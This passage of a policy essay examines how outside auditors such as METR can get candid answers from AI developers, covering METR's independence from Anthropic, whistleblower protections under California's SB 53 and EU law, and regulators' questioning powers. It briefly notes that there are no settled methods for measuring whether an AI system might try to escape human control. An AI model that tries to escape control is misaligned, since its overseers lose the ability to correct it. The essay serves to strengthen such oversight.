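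Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give assessors any further information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which developers should explain. If developers applied this to interviews, an auditor who was refused access to a particular engineer would at least be given a reason, which the auditor could record and test. They also want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They recommend that the developer publish which of the assessors' recommendations it will adopt, which could encourage employees who now see no point in speaking up.

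### Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host evaluators such as METR, comparing the arrangement to supervisors embedded in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot opt out of supervision, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges argues that METR's staff must know this. Anthropic could instead have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers of oversight.

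Gyges considers METR's personal ties to Anthropic an even more serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

The objection also covers METR's funding and size. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects METR was always the intended recipient but admits this can't be proved. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

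METR says that donations fund its work, and that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain. Its record is probably better evidence of its independence. In May 2026, METR published its finding that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

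These cases show that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its access. But both times METR agreed that the risk was low, so neither case shows what would happen if METR found a danger serious enough to delay a profitable release. METR has also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected how it wrote an earlier report. Gyges's point about revocable access is therefore still largely unanswered.

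Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants companies to make the evidence itself public. A more independent auditor would face the same problems, because government powers would help it get answers from engineers but not interpret them.

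A small audit team can't rely on chance to find the employees who know about a serious problem. If ten people in a company of 3,000 know about it, an auditor who interviews 100 employees chosen at random has only about a 29% chance of reaching at least one of them. The team therefore depends on those people to come forward, or on colleagues to suggest their names.

### What whistleblower law protects

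Employees who come forward have some legal protection, but it was mostly designed for reports to managers and public authorities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models to punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers, or to make rules or contracts that prevent such reports. The protection applies when:

- the employee's job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents;
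- the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk (broadly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident);
- the report goes to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

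An engineer who tells METR that a grader received the chain of thought might not meet any of these conditions. The engineer may train models rather than manage risk, the error may not pose a specific danger, and METR is not on the list. A broader California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking, but it too covers reports to public bodies and people inside the company. An engineer who wants legal protection should probably make an official report as well as tell the auditor.

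SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The prohibition might well cover a company's written answers to an auditor. If so, the company's lawyers have reason to make sure those answers are true and to keep them short.

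In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who report a breach internally or to a public authority. An employer that then penalises them must prove that it had a proper justification. People who disclose a breach publicly are protected only in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

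Companies can have an outside party run their internal reporting channel, and the directive's preamble mentions auditors as an option. A developer could therefore make its AI auditor an official channel, so that the directive would protect staff who reported a breach to the auditor. This would not cover every interview answer, since many training errors break no law. It may also be of little use to engineers who work in California.

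### Officials who can demand answers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. The Commission has weaker powers to question individual employees under the AI Act than under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

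| Power | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information from the company | Yes | Yes |
| Examine systems directly | Can evaluate the model, including through access to source code | Can inspect premises and require access to algorithms |
| Question individuals | No express power to interview staff, but can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company | Can interview anyone who consents, and can question staff during an inspection |
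| Penalise incorrect or misleading information | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine of up to 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover |

A company can draft and clear its reply to an information request under the AI Act, just as it can with an auditor's questionnaire. Even with the threat of a large fine, officials may never hear from the engineer who knows the company's records are incomplete. Under the Digital Services Act, they could interview that engineer, or a former employee, if the person agreed.

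The Digital Services Act also helps private auditors by requiring large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, answer the auditor's oral or written questions, and refrain from influencing the audit. AI developers have these duties only for services that fall under the Act, but the duties would be a good model for a law on AI auditing.

Outside assessment is becoming compulsory for some AI developers. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. These rules make assessment harder to avoid, but a developer that can choose its assessor can also replace one who asks awkward questions.

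### Permission in writing

Because the law seldom protects an answer to a private auditor, the developer has to give its staff permission. Homewood and colleagues recommend that managers explain employees' exact legal obligations and what they should share with reviewers. The safest way to do this is on a page that the company signs before the first interview and sends to everyone the auditor might want to question. It could contain these terms:

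- "You may answer any question about how we trained, tested and monitored this model. Your confidentiality agreement does not prevent this."
- "You may speak to the auditor alone. A manager or company lawyer will attend only if you ask."
- "We will not try to find out who told the auditor what."
- "If an answer would reveal a trade secret, say so, and the auditor will arrange a more secure way to see it."
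- "We will not discipline you for revealing too much by mistake in an interview."

The company would probably insist on exceptions, such as for personal data or information that would help somebody build a weapon. Specific exceptions do little harm, because an engineer can tell whether an answer falls under one. An exception for "sensitive information" would bring back most of the uncertainty about what engineers may say.

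A written agreement between the company and the researchers on what they could share with METR, and how, might not have prevented the dispute at OpenAI, which may have concerned documents or messages rather than interview answers. But both sides could have compared what happened with the agreed terms.

The auditor should bring a copy to each interview and ask whether anyone has given the engineer different instructions.
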